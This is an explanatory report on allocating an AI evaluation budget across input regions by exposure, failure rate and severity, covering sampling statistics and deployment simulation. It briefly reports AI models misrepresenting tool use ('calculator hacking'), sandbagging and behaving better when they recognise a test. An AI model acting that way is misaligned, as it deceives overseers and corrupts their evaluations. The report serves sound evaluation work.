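# How to divide a limited AI evaluation budget by risk

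## What a limited testing budget is spent on

An AI evaluation is a set of tests that a developer, an outside auditor or a government institute runs on an AI system, usually before release, to learn what it can do and how it tends to behave. Each test takes money and time, because somebody has to write or collect the input, run the system on it and judge the output. Users will send the system far more kinds of input than any budget covers, so evaluators have to choose which kinds to test. Dividing the budget by risk means spending more on the kinds of input where failures seem frequent or severe.

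In this report, a test means running the system on one input and grading the result, and the budget is the number of tests the evaluator can run. For a chatbot, the input may be a single message. For an agent (a system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor), the input is the whole starting situation, including the instructions, files and permissions, and the evaluator grades everything the agent does.

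### Why nobody can test everything

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. OpenAI had more than 1 billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each user sent one message a day, an evaluation of 1,000 tests would equal about a millionth of one day's traffic. A failure that occurs in one message in a million would then happen about 1,000 times a day, but would have roughly a 0.1% chance of appearing in the evaluation.

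A bigger budget helps less than one might hope, because inputs vary so much. Testing before release cannot anticipate every failure, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which gives the example of harmful requests that get past a model's safety training when rephrased in the past tense. Testing an input once is also not enough, because language models usually produce their output partly at random. Jones and colleagues found that many attacks that seem to fail have a small chance of working, and so succeed if repeated often enough.

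Evaluators test a sample of inputs and at some point stop. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, describe stopping as a trade-off, because further testing reveals more kinds of failure but takes time and money, while an early release leaves some of them undiscovered. They add that testers of conventional software typically try to cover the possible inputs evenly, whereas testers of AI systems usually try to match the mix of inputs that users will send after release.

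The simplest plan gives every kind of input the same number of tests. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) evaluated this plan in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, using 824 recorded tests of a customer-service agent in 70 airline scenarios. The agent never failed in 24 of the scenarios, which took up 34% of the uniform plan's budget. The plan also gave each scenario the same number of tests regardless of how serious a failure would be. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury scored a failure on a read-only request as 1 and a failure in a scenario with an irreversible action as 5.

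Planning how to divide a testing budget can help even an evaluator who only wants an average score. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) divided a budget of 1,100 model outputs between new programming tasks and repeat runs of tasks already tried. The planned division gave narrower error ranges than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%.

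### Regions, and an invented example

To plan anything, the evaluator first has to sort the inputs into groups. A region (statisticians say "stratum") is a group of inputs that the evaluator treats as one unit when dividing the budget. Three numbers describe it:

- Exposure is the share of real use that falls in the region.
- The failure rate is the probability that an input drawn from the region produces the failure in question.
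- Severity is a number for how bad one such failure would be, on a scale that the evaluator chooses.

Each region $i$ has an exposure $e_i$, a failure rate $p_i$ and a severity $s_i$. Prevalence, the share of all real use that ends in failure, is $\sum_i e_i p_i$. Expected harm, the average severity per input with successes counted as zero, is $\sum_i e_i p_i s_i$.

In this invented example, a developer is about to release a general-purpose assistant, and an evaluator has 1,000 tests to divide among four regions. Region A holds ordinary questions, where a failure is a wrong answer that misleads somebody. Region B holds coding agents with write access, where a failure can damage a user's files. Region C holds requests about dangerous science, where a failure is giving real help. Region D holds long tasks that the system carries out unattended, where a failure is a serious action that nobody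 authorised.

| Region | Exposure | Failure rate | Severity | Failures per 100,000 inputs | Expected harm per input | Tests in proportion to exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary questions | 90% | 0.1% | 1 | 90 | 0.0009 | 900 |
| B: coding agents with write access | 8% | 2% | 10 | 160 | 0.0160 | 80 |
| C: dangerous-science requests | 1.9% | 1% | 100 | 19 | 0.0190 | 19 |
| D: long unattended tasks | 0.1% | 10% | 100 | 10 | 0.0100 | 1 |
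| All use | 100% | 0.279% | | 279 | 0.0459 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is 0.279%, and expected harm is 0.0459 per input. Regions A and B produce about 90% of the failures, but regions C and D, which together account for 2% of use, produce 63% of the expected harm.

The last column shows proportional allocation, which gives each region tests in proportion to its exposure. It is the natural choice for an evaluator who wants the tests to resemble real use, but it gives region D only one test, which has a 90% chance of passing. The chance that all 19 tests in region C pass is about 83%. Roughly three in four evaluations would therefore show no failures in regions C and D, where most of the harm lies.

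(The reader has an advantage here. The evaluator can often estimate the exposures from usage records and can set the severities, but the failure rates are what the tests are for.)

### What a small number of tests can support

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that results from chance in which inputs were sampled. For a failure rate $p$ and $n$ independent tests, it equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If the evaluator draws all 1,000 tests at random from real use and the true prevalence is 0.279%, the standard error is 0.167 percentage points, more than half the prevalence. The evaluator expects about three failures and could easily see one or five. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tests. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade outlet, a draft by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation includes a request that evaluators report standard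 errors or confidence intervals with their results.

The formula is no use when nothing fails. Substituting an observed rate of zero for $p$ gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the system never fails. In the example, where the true prevalence is 0.279%, about 6% of evaluations with 1,000 tests would find no failures.

The better tool for a clean record is the rule of three, and its derivation is short. If the failure rate is $p$, one test passes with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent tests all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. The evaluator rules out every value of $p$ for which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance, so the largest value still standing solves

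$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and therefore

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. A thousand tests without a failure therefore support a bound of 0.3% at 95% confidence, but no lower. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The approximation is good when $n$ is above about 30 but fails for very small samples. With one failure-free test in region D, it gives a bound of 300%, while the exact equation gives 95%.

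*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the same rule to set an upper limit on the rate of a side effect that no trial participant had, and that they apply it separately to subgroups such as age bands. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied it to AI safety benchmarks. If a model produces no harmful outputs on 520 prompts, the size of one widely used benchmark, the upper limit on its rate of harmful outputs is 0.57%. Kaur also calculated how often a flawed model would pass such a test. A model that produces a harmful output on one prompt in 1,000 would produce none on 520 prompts 59.4% of the time. For a model that does so on one prompt in 10,000, the figure is 94.9%.

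The rule also applies to the 24 airline scenarios in which the agent never failed. Each scenario had between 6 and 17 tests. Even 17 tests without a failure leave an upper bound of 16% on a scenario's failure rate, and 6 leave 39%. Some of the budget that looks wasted in hindsight may therefore have gone to scenarios that do sometimes fail, and an evaluator could not have known beforehand which ones.

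The derivation depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that test results are independent. If an evaluator writes ten variants of each prompt, results within a family of variants tend to agree, so the tests provide less information than their number suggests. With a correlation of 0.1 within families of ten, a correction that Kaur calls rough reduces 1,000 tests to the equivalent of about 526 independent ones. The second assumption is that the tested inputs come from the same mix as the inputs the claim is about. Kaur shows that without some link between test inputs and real use, a clean record places no limit on failures in real use, because the failures may be in a part of real use that the tests hardly cover. Region D is such a part. Nine hundred clean tests in region A bound the failure rate on ordinary questions at 0.33% but don't change the bound for region D.

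### Three questions a budget can serve

Whether one test in region D is a mistake depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluation scores are inferences rather than measurements, and that they rest on a prior decision about what to measure. Three aims matter for budgets, and they lead to different allocations of tests.

By the 1990s, software engineers had distinguished two uses of a testing budget. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, call them "operational testing" and "debug testing". In operational testing, the tester gives a program the same mix of inputs as in real use and waits for failures. In debug testing, the tester looks for faults in order to remove them. Debug testing may find more faults, but only operational testing yields a defensible estimate of reliability.

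The frequency question is how often the system fails in real use, or how much harm to expect from it. The answer has to cover all of real use, so the evaluator must either sample inputs as they occur or know how the sample differs from real use and correct for the difference. An evaluator who spent the whole budget on region D would learn D's failure rate to within about one percentage point, but nothing about the other 99.9% of use. Evaluators with this question therefore spread tests widely and add more in the regions that contribute most to uncertainty about the overall estimate.

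The existence question is whether the system can fail in a given way at all. Evaluators usually ask it about dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can give working help with a biological weapon under any conditions a determined user could arrange. A representative sample is close to useless here. Nineteen ordinary requests from region C would probably all pass, whereas 300 would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, and it makes sense to use them on the wordings and tools that seem most likely to cause a failure.

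A reproduced failure is much stronger evidence about whether a system is capable of that failure than a clean benchmark result is. Suppose a search procedure has a 5% chance of reporting a reproducible failure in a system that is incapable of it. Kaur calculates that a reproduced failure then multiplies the odds that the system is capable by 20. A clean benchmark result barely changes those odds, because a capable system that seldom shows the capability would probably have passed too. How hard the evaluator tried to elicit the capability therefore matters a great deal. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation (the prompts, tools and other help the model had) is a claim about only one testing configuration. It cites work by the evaluation group METR in which changing the elicitation made more difference on certain agent tasks than changing the model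 version.

Showing that a failure can happen does not show how often it happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a successful demonstration leaves open in what circumstances the system would attempt the behavior and how often it would succeed. One reproduced failure in region C would justify alarm about the capability, but the failure rate could still be 1% or 0.001%.

The remaining aim is for the developer to find and fix as many serious failures as possible before release, so the evaluator wants to uncover the most severity per test. In the example, one test uncovers on average 10 units of severity in region D, 1 in C, 0.2 in B and 0.001 in A. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury use an objective of this kind, the sum of severities over all failures found. They say that it calls for concentrated testing, whereas estimating an average can call for more scenarios with fewer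 tests each.

Following the objective literally would mean running all 1,000 tests in region D and finding about 100 failures there. That would be a poor plan for two reasons that Frankl and colleagues raise.

The hundredth failure found in region D may well have the same cause as the first, in which case the developer learns little from it. Exposure also matters, because fixing a failure that almost never happens in real use hardly improves the system. Removing every failure in region C would cut expected harm by 41%, compared with 22% for region D, even though tests in C find failures a tenth as often.

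Frankl and colleagues found that neither of the two styles of testing was better in general. In some of their models, the technique that was best at finding failures left a less reliable program than the other did, because the problems it found were trivial. As a rule of thumb for finding bugs quickly, lecture slides from Colorado State University (2020) recommend following real use when testing is quick and limited, and testing evenly across the inputs when the system must be highly reliable. Most failures in highly reliable systems come from rare and special cases, which testing by real use misses.

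### Four ways to spend the budget

Evaluators can use four methods to deliberately depart from proportional allocation. Each starts with some form of risk weight, a number set before testing that determines how much of the budget a region gets.

In stratified sampling, the evaluator decides in advance how many tests each region gets, then draws inputs at random within each region. The evaluator weights each region's failure rate by that region's share of use, so a region can get far more tests than its share without distorting the overall failure rate.

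Importance sampling works on individual inputs instead of whole regions. The evaluator draws an input more often when the system seems more likely to fail on it. The evaluator then multiplies each result by an importance weight, which corrects for drawing that input more or less often than it occurs in real use.

In adaptive testing, the evaluator spends part of the budget, then uses the results to choose later tests. If a region turns out worse than expected, the evaluator can assign more tests to it while the evaluation is still running.

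Red-teaming is a search, by people or by other AI models, for inputs that make the system fail. In risk-prioritised red-teaming, the searchers start with the regions that have the highest risk weights, and they aim more to find failures and get them fixed than to measure how often they occur.

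## Estimating risk by region before testing

Before running any tests, the evaluator needs a risk weight for each region. A natural choice is the region's estimated expected harm, which is its exposure times its failure rate times its severity. It helps to estimate these three numbers separately, rather than just label each region high, medium or low risk, because they come from different sources and go wrong in different ways. Usage records can give a fairly accurate estimate of the exposure of a common use. Guesses at failure rates are often wrong by a factor of two or more, and severity is largely a value judgement. The errors also multiply, so an evaluator who estimates each number at half its true value gets an eighth of the right weight.

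Some aims need fewer than three numbers. An evaluator who only wants to know how common a failure is can leave out severity, and exposure matters much less when the question is whether the failure occurs at all.

### Drawing the regions

A useful region contains inputs that fail at similar rates and do similar damage. Suppose that 5% of the coding agents in region B can also delete backups, and that these agents fail 20% of the time while the others fail about 1% of the time. The failure rate for the whole region is still about 2%, but the agents that can delete backups cause about half of the failures. If the evaluator draws 80 tests at random from region B, only about four will involve such an agent. An evaluator who suspects a difference like this should split the region.

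The budget limits the number of regions. *FailureScope* (2026), which diagnoses a model's weaknesses by sorting tasks into clusters, treats three tests per cluster as the minimum for a reliable failure rate. Dividing 25 tests evenly among 25 clusters provides only one each. Even three tests are very few when failures are rare, since three tests without a failure leave an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate. An evaluator with 1,000 tests who wants zero failures to indicate a rate below 3% in every region needs about 100 tests per region, and so can cover at most ten regions.

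The boundaries have to depend on things the evaluator knows before testing. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury described each of their airline scenarios by 17 features, such as whether it involved a payment or an irreversible action. They took every feature from the task description so that test results could not leak into the plan. For general-purpose systems, the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a good place to find such features. In it, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues list dozens of possible sources of risk, including access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of users. In the example, tool access separates region B from region A, and the lack of oversight separates region D from region B.

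No list of regions is complete, so it is worth keeping one region for inputs that fit nowhere else and giving it at least a few tests. The code similarly requires some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

### How safety frameworks choose which dangers to test

Regulators and developers have already made part of the choice for the most severe dangers. Companies that sign the EU code commit to listing large-scale risks, using past incidents, near misses and what they know about similar models. They keep the risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities and could have a wide impact. They must also include four dangers regardless of what they find: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They then estimate the probability and severity of each risk. CSET,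 a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable.

Samwald and colleagues also write that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, which is the idea behind dividing a budget by risk. But the code lets companies express their estimates in words, for example by rating a risk as "unlikely" with a "high" impact. An evaluator can rank regions using such ratings, but has to convert them into numbers before using them to divide 1,000 tests.

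OpenAI applies a stricter filter. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it says it tracks a capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a capability must meet all five criteria. It also reports that OpenAI put autonomous replication and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) into a separate research category for dangers that are poorly understood or hard to evaluate. It makes sense for a company to plan tests around what it can measure, but this means a danger's absence from the tracked list is no evidence that the risk is low.

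OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents how the company meets Californian and European rules, covers the same four dangers as the EU code. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI prioritizes biological weapons over other weapons because of their higher potential severity, and it says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It expects to address many manipulation risks by monitoring the system after release. OpenAI therefore seems to set its priorities mainly by severity and testability, with little visible consideration of exposure.

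The frameworks supply regions like C and D. Misleading answers to ordinary questions and damaged files mostly fall below the frameworks' thresholds, even though regions A and B produce about 90% of the failures in the example. The evaluator has to add regions like A and B from usage records.

The frameworks also affect how much evidence a dangerous region needs. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because the company could not rule it out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) reported that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. Under such a rule, a developer who tests too little cannot be reassured by seeing no failures.

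### Estimating exposure from past use

The evaluator can estimate exposure from records of how people used the previous model, by sampling past conversations, sorting them into regions and counting. With 10,000 conversations, the standard error on region B's 8% is about 0.27 percentage points, which is good enough. Region D would appear only about ten times, so its estimate could easily be off by a third. Sorting mistakes also matter more for rare uses. If the evaluator mistakes one in 1,000 ordinary questions for a long unattended task, region D's apparent exposure nearly doubles, from 0.1% to 0.19%.

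A harder question is whether the next model's users will behave like the last model's. The best evidence comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI. They took conversations that users had had with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about using tools. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour was the forecast of how common it would be after release. Once the new model was out, the researchers ran the same grader on its real conversations to check the forecasts. In total they analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, held between August 2025 and March 2026.

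This method, called deployment simulation, estimates prevalence directly, without defining regions or multiplying exposures by failure rates. But like any exposure estimate from old records, it assumes that the mix of inputs will stay roughly the same.

Williams and colleagues tested whether the simulation could predict which misbehaviours would become more common. They compared it with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts, though this is a small sample. Across all 27 comparable cases, including those where the rate hardly changed, the simulation was correct 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

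The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, gives their median error as a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, they compared the simulation with a naive forecast that the previous model's rates would continue. Overall, the simulation did not beat the naive forecast. It was closer for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

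The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better estimate.

Most of the large errors came from the simulation itself, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues found this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, and the rates still differed even though the model and the mix of inputs were the same. They suspect the main cause was a difference between their software and the software that serves real users. Without that problem, their largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Past conversations therefore seem to be a decent guide to exposure for ordinary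 chat with a similar model.

That conclusion does not extend to every region. The sample left out business accounts, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), access by other companies' software, and any conversation with an attached file, so it contained little that resembles region B. In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. They used another language model to imitate the tools' responses, because letting the new model act on live systems could have caused the harm they wanted to forecast. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code files and past tool responses, a judging model picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

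Outside evaluators rarely have a developer's records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 conversations for each model, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. An outsider can get a rough idea of chat behaviour this way, but WildChat probably reveals little about coding agents or long unattended tasks.

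Another advantage of real conversations over purpose-built tests is that models seldom recognise them as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use. OpenAI gives a figure of 5.1% for simulated conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so conventional tests may underestimate the failure rate in real use.

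Records of past use are little help in predicting how people will use new capabilities. When a new release adds a tool, or can work unattended for a day instead of an hour, people start to send requests that appear nowhere in those records. Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence about such jumps. In the example, region D is the most vulnerable to this error. If long unattended tasks grew from 0.1% to 1% of use, replacing ordinary questions, total expected harm would roughly triple, from 0.0459 to 0.136 per input. For new uses, the evaluator has to rely on the kinds of evidence that Samwald and colleagues list for assessing risks without the model, such as market analyses, forecasts and surveys.

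Rare failures are a separate problem because the sample may be too small to include them. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

### Guessing failure rates

The evaluator also needs a prior estimate of each region's failure rate. The simplest source is the previous model's results, and the GPT-5.4 forecasts show that these are hard to improve on when little has changed. But failure rates can be unstable. Over the four releases that Williams and colleagues studied, the rate of hateful content per 100,000 replies went from 11.4 to 38.0, down to 17.8 and back up to 39.0. Rates also changed while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. An evaluator who relies on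 one earlier measurement should probably allow for an error of a factor of two or three in either direction.

Earlier results are most misleading when a failure requires skill. If the previous model rarely gave real help with dangerous science because it knew too little, its good record in region C doesn't help predict what a more knowledgeable model will do.

Evaluators can fill gaps in the record with a surrogate, a cheaper model whose behaviour they use to guess where the tested model will fail. Because it costs little to run, they can try it on thousands of inputs from every region. Its failure rates can differ from the tested model's as long as the ratios between regions are similar, since the division of the budget depends only on those ratios. But the ratios can also be wrong. A small model might fail 40% of long tasks because it loses track of its instructions, and never give real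 help with dangerous science because it lacks the knowledge. A stronger model could easily fail more often on dangerous science than on long tasks. Comparing the two models on a few inputs from each region before relying on the surrogate would catch the worst mismatches.

A classifier uses an input's features to estimate how likely the system is to fail on it, so it can rank inputs within a region as well as the regions themselves. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury fitted a simple statistical model to their 17 features and the results so far to predict failure rates for scenarios they had not yet tried. The predictions helped only while the researchers had run few tests.

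Scores of this kind can also help find inputs that fail only occasionally. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) starts with prompts that have passed a few runs, ranks them by how likely they seem to fail if run again, and selects the highest-ranked for many more runs.

Classifiers learn from recorded failures, so they may give low scores to new kinds of failure. The challenging prompts in OpenAI's study had a similar weakness. They were inputs on which earlier models had misbehaved, and they predicted the direction of change little better than chance.

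When there is no relevant data, as with a new capability, the evaluator has to ask experts. Their recent forecasts suggest they tend to underestimate capability. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

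Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

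Not every forecast was this far off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly good. On FrontierMath, for example, the median forecast was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. That error matters to evaluators worried about dangerous capabilities, since hacking is one of them. Todd also reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output yet.

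These forecasts predict benchmark scores, not failure rates, and the correction they suggest differs between regions. In region C, a failure means giving real help, so an expert who underestimates the model's capability will guess a failure rate that is too low. In region A, a failure is a wrong answer, so the same expert will probably guess too high. In region D, the guess could be too high or too low, because a more capable agent makes fewer blunders but can also do more without permission. The evaluator should therefore raise expert guesses only where failure takes skill.

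### Scoring severity

Evaluators often set severity with a rule, so that two people who score the same scenario get the same number. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury used this one for their airline agent:

| What the scenario involves | Severity |
|---|---|
| An irreversible action | 5 |
| A change to a record, with a payment or a required confirmation | 4 |
| A change to a record, with neither | 3 |
| Only looking up information | 1 |

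They calculated each score from the task description and kept it fixed throughout the evaluation. This prevents an evaluator from lowering a score to make an embarrassing failure seem less serious.

The rule still depends heavily on judgement. The evaluator has to decide whether an irreversible mistake is five, 50 or 500 times as bad as a failed lookup. Because the rule multiplies severity by failure rate, these ratios matter as much as the failure rates do. In the example, severity runs from 1 to 100. If the evaluator scored region A as 1 and the other three regions as 5, regions C and D would account for 14% of expected harm instead of 63%.

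The airline rule bases severity on what the agent does to records, which is reasonable for an airline. An answer to a dangerous-science request changes no records, so the same rule would give region C the lowest severity score, 1. A general-purpose assistant needs a rule that also covers what other people can do with its output. The EU code suggests other features to consider, such as whether the harm would spread quickly, set off other harms or be hard to reverse, and whether a few people could cause a great deal of it.

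A fixed score also describes the scenario, not the failure that occurs. If an agent should cancel a booking but does nothing, the rule may count an irreversible failure even though the customer can ask again. If the agent should only look up a booking but cancels it by mistake, the rule counts that failure as 1. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that their scores cannot reflect the severity of a new failure, and warn that a badly specified score could lead an evaluator to undertest the most important scenarios.

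A region's severity is an average, which may depend on a few extreme cases. A severity of 100 in region C could mean that every failure is about equally bad, or that 99 out of 100 failures have a severity of 10 and the other has a severity of about 9,000. Nobody can learn which is true from a handful of failures, so the evaluator has to analyze how the harm would come about. OpenAI's cut-off of 50 deaths or $1 billion doesn't help much, because it determines which dangers count as severe but not how much worse one is than another.

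### From estimates to risk weights

In the running example, suppose the evaluator estimates the exposures correctly from usage records and sets severities as before. The previous model failed 0.2% of the time in region A and 3% in region B, and the evaluator expects the same rates from the new model. In region C the previous model failed 0.1% of the time, but the evaluator raises the estimate to 0.5% because the new model has more scientific knowledge. Region D is too new to have a record, and experts suggest a failure rate of 5%.

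| Region | Exposure | Guessed failure rate | Severity | Risk weight | Share of total weight | Share with the true failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary questions | 90% | 0.2% | 1 | 0.0018 | 4% | 2% |
| B: coding agents with write access | 8% | 3% | 10 | 0.0240 | 60% | 35% |
| C: dangerous-science requests | 1.9% | 0.5% | 100 | 0.0095 | 24% | 41% |
| D: long unattended tasks | 0.1% | 5% | 100 | 0.0050 | 12% | 22% |

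Each guess is within a factor of two of the truth, which would be a good result in practice. Even so, regions C and D get 36% of the weight instead of 63%, though that is still far more than the 2% of tests they would get under proportional allocation.

The table treats each guess as a single number, which understates the risk in the regions the evaluator knows least about. Suppose the evaluator thinks the failure rate in region C is equally likely to be 0.05%, 0.5% or 5%. The middle value is 0.5%, but the average is 1.85%, and expected harm depends on the average. Using the average instead of the middle value raises region C's share of the total weight from 24% to 53%. Almost all of the increase comes from the 5% figure, so the evaluator should have a reason for including it. Checking that figure takes fairly few tests. If the failure rate were 5%, 60 tests in region C would have less than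 a 5% chance of finding no failures.

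## Dividing the budget among fixed regions

Stratified sampling, in which the evaluator fixes each region's number of tests in advance, has a simple error formula. The evaluator can therefore compare ways of dividing 1,000 tests before running any.

### The estimate and its error

If region $i$ gets $n_i$ tests and $k_i$ of them fail, its observed failure rate is $\hat p_i = k_i/n_i$. The stratified estimate of prevalence weights each observed rate by the region's exposure:

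$$\hat P = \sum_i e_i \hat p_i.$$

Suppose an evaluator gives regions A, B, C and D 680, 268, 45 and 7 tests and sees 1, 5, 0 and 1 failures. The estimate is $0.9 \times 1/680 + 0.08 \times 5/268 + 0.001 \times 1/7$, or about 0.30%, close to the true 0.279%. Dividing the seven failures by 1,000 would give 0.7%, which is far too high because the evaluator tests the failure-prone regions more heavily than people use them.

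Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, a textbook on surveys, proves that the stratified estimate is right on average however the evaluator divides the tests. Every region must get at least one, and the exposures must be correct, since no amount of testing corrects an error in them. The division affects only the precision. Write $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ for the standard deviation of a single result in region $i$. Because the evaluator samples each region independently, the variances add up:

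$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat P) = \sum_i \frac{e_i^2 \sigma_i^2}{n_i}.$$

The standard error is the square root of this sum. (The formula treats real use as unlimited, which is reasonable when users send billions of messages.)

Under proportional allocation, $n_i = n e_i$, where $n$ is the whole budget. In the example, this gives a standard error of 0.166 percentage points, hardly better than the 0.167 from drawing all 1,000 tests at random, ignoring regions. Proportional allocation removes only the error that arises when random sampling tests a region more or less than its share. That error is small here because failure rates are low in every region.

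Equal allocation gives each region 250 tests and raises the standard error to 0.194 points, because region A, with 90% of use, gets only a quarter of the budget. But it supports a separate claim about every region. If all 250 tests in a region pass, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1.2%.

Equal allocation can be more precise than proportional allocation. Cochran estimates the total population of 64 American cities in 1930 from a sample of 24, with the 16 largest cities as one stratum and the other 48 as another. The standard error is about 2.4 million people with a simple random sample, 1.4 million with proportional allocation and 1.0 million with equal allocation. Equal allocation does better here because it samples more of the large cities, which differ from one another much more than the small ones do.

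### Neyman allocation

The best division for estimating prevalence takes only a few lines to derive. Write $a_i = e_i\sigma_i$ and let $T$ be the sum of the $a_i$ over all regions. Expanding the square on the right confirms that

$$\sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{n_i} = \frac{T^2}{n} + \sum_i n_i\left(\frac{a_i}{n_i} - \frac{T}{n}\right)^2.$$

The left side is the variance. On the right, $T^2/n$ is the same for every division of $n$ tests, and the remaining sum is never negative. It is zero only when $a_i/n_i$ is the same in every region, so the best allocation is

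$$n_i = n\,\frac{e_i\sigma_i}{\sum_j e_j\sigma_j}.$$

Neyman (1934) derived this rule for population surveys by splitting up the variance in much the same way. In the example, the rule gives 680 tests to region A, 268 to B, 45 to C and 7 to D, and the standard error falls to 0.132 percentage points. Proportional allocation would need about 1,570 tests to reach the same standard error.

The safest region still gets two thirds of the budget because a region's share is proportional to both its exposure and $\sigma_i$, and for rare failures $\sigma_i$ is close to the square root of the failure rate. Region D fails 100 times as often as region A but gets only about ten times as many tests per unit of use. Neyman gave a similar warning about surveys of Polish workers, where skipping a sparsely populated area can be a mistake because the area may be so large that it contains as many workers as the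 others.

The square root also makes the rule fairly insensitive to wrong guesses. With the guessed failure rates from the previous section (0.2%, 3%, 0.5% and 5%), the evaluator would run 726, 246, 24 and 4 tests, and the standard error would be 0.134 points instead of 0.132. Larger mistakes can raise the standard error more, and Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment can be worse than proportional allocation. The evaluator can also run a small pilot to estimate the standard deviations, although *TS-Neyman* (2026) cautions that a plan built on early results can assign too many tests to regions that looked variable by chance.

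Estimating the error after testing is harder than planning for it. Cochran notes that estimating the variance requires at least two observations per stratum, and proportional allocation gives region D only one. Even with more tests, a region without failures has an observed standard deviation of zero. Region A accounts for 68% of the variance under the Neyman plan, yet there is about a 51% chance that all of its 680 tests pass. If they do, an evaluator who puts the observed rates into the formula will leave out the largest source of error. For a region without failures, it would be safer to use the failure rate guessed before testing.

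### Weighting by severity

If all failures in a region are equally severe, one test there produces harm with a standard deviation of $s_i\sigma_i$. To estimate expected harm, the evaluator therefore puts severity into Neyman's rule:

$$n_i \propto e_i s_i \sigma_i.$$

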